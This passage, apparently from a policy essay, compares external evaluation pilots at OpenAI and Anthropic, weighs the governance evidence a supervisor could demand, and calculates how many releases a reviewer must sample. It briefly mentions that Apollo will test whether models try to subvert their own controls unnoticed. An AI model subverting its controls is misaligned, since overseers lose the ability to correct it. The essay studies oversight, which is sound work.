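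| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to four questions about whether models undermine controls | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | OpenAI must confirm what staff said, or Apollo must establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

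Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and can bring disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The committee therefore gets information that doesn't depend on the company's managers.

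Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than assessment. He welcomes the programme overall, because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

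NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this worry. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's restrictions on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. If so, Apollo's right to explain the limits of its review publicly will matter a lot, because readers could otherwise take a report that found no problems as reassurance.

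OpenAI has still made some progress in a year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes contracts that required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

The pilots cover models and safeguards, and their terms would make it difficult to study governance. If a researcher told Apollo that a manager had ignored her objection to a training run, Apollo could not publish her account unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but readers would not know what. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most embarrassing to its managers.

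The OpenAI pilots also expire on their own. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI can limit scrutiny by not agreeing to the next round. The bill to place government evaluators inside developers would remove that choice.

### What a supervisor could ask for

METR's reviews show roughly what outsiders can obtain when a company cooperates. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A supervisor could demand all of this and more, but what it needs depends on whether the law prescribes governance structures or sets outcome-based requirements.

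| Evidence | Design it mainly tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Charters, appointment letters and reporting lines | Prescribed structure | They show who has a power, whether or not anyone has ever used it |
| Minutes and attendance records | Prescribed structure | Staff can write them with an inspector in mind |
| The risk team's staff, budget and computing power | Both | The company can count people who mostly do other work |
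| Audit findings and the dates managers dealt with them | Both | The auditors may have avoided difficult subjects |
| Complete files on past releases | Outcome-based | Only an expert will notice that a test is missing |
| Objections that managers overruled | Outcome-based | Staff may have stopped putting them in writing |
| Confidential interviews with current and former staff | Outcome-based | People may be afraid to talk, or may have a grudge |

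The release files are probably the most useful item. The supervisor should choose which releases to examine from a complete list, including updates and models for internal use, because a company would offer its best examples. The supervisor can then use original messages and test logs to establish when the tests finished, when the risk officer saw the results, who objected and what the decision-maker replied. If the officer signed an hour after receiving 200 pages, the signature is weak evidence of a careful review.

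An overruled objection doesn't prove that governance failed. The manager may have had a better argument, and a company that upheld every objection would struggle to release anything. The outside supervisor has to judge whether the manager understood the objection and answered it seriously. A record with no objections is harder to interpret than one with overruled objections.

Interviews can help explain why staff stay silent. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages staff to speak up, bans retaliation and has a procedure for AI safety concerns, as a supervisor would want. But three researchers whom OpenAI fired say their former colleagues are afraid to speak. An official could better judge whether they are right from twenty confidential interviews than from the policy, provided that managers don't choose the interviewees or learn what they said. Former employees are worth including because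 they have less to lose.

### How many releases to check

A made-up example shows why a supervisor should examine decisions and not wait for results. Suppose that managers at a developer ignore a valid objection in one release out of ten. The chance that a supervisor who reviews *n* releases will find at least one such case is

1 − 0.9^*n*

Reviewing six releases gives the supervisor a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision, and reviewing twelve gives a 72 per cent chance. To reach 95 per cent, the supervisor would have to review 29. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad decision. A reviewer who misses half of them has only a 46 per cent chance with twelve releases, about the same as a perfect reviewer has with six. Hiring better reviewers can therefore help as much as doubling the number of releases reviewed.

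Now suppose the supervisor looks only at harm, and the developer has made ten releases without a disaster. If *p* is the chance of a disaster in each release, the chance of ten safe ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean releases are still compatible with a 26 per cent risk of disaster per release. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the clean record alone can't rule it out. To get the upper bound on that risk below 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 releases without a disaster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, 299 releases would take about 90 years.

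Both calculations assume that releases are independent and that the rate stays the same, which is unlikely. Bad decisions probably cluster in periods when a competitor has just launched something, so a supervisor who samples a quiet year could find nothing wrong. The supervisor would do better to include the most hurried releases on purpose, though the formula would no longer apply to that sample. Successive models also share training methods and safeguards, so ten safe releases may amount to only a few separate tests, and they are weak evidence about a much more capable eleventh model.
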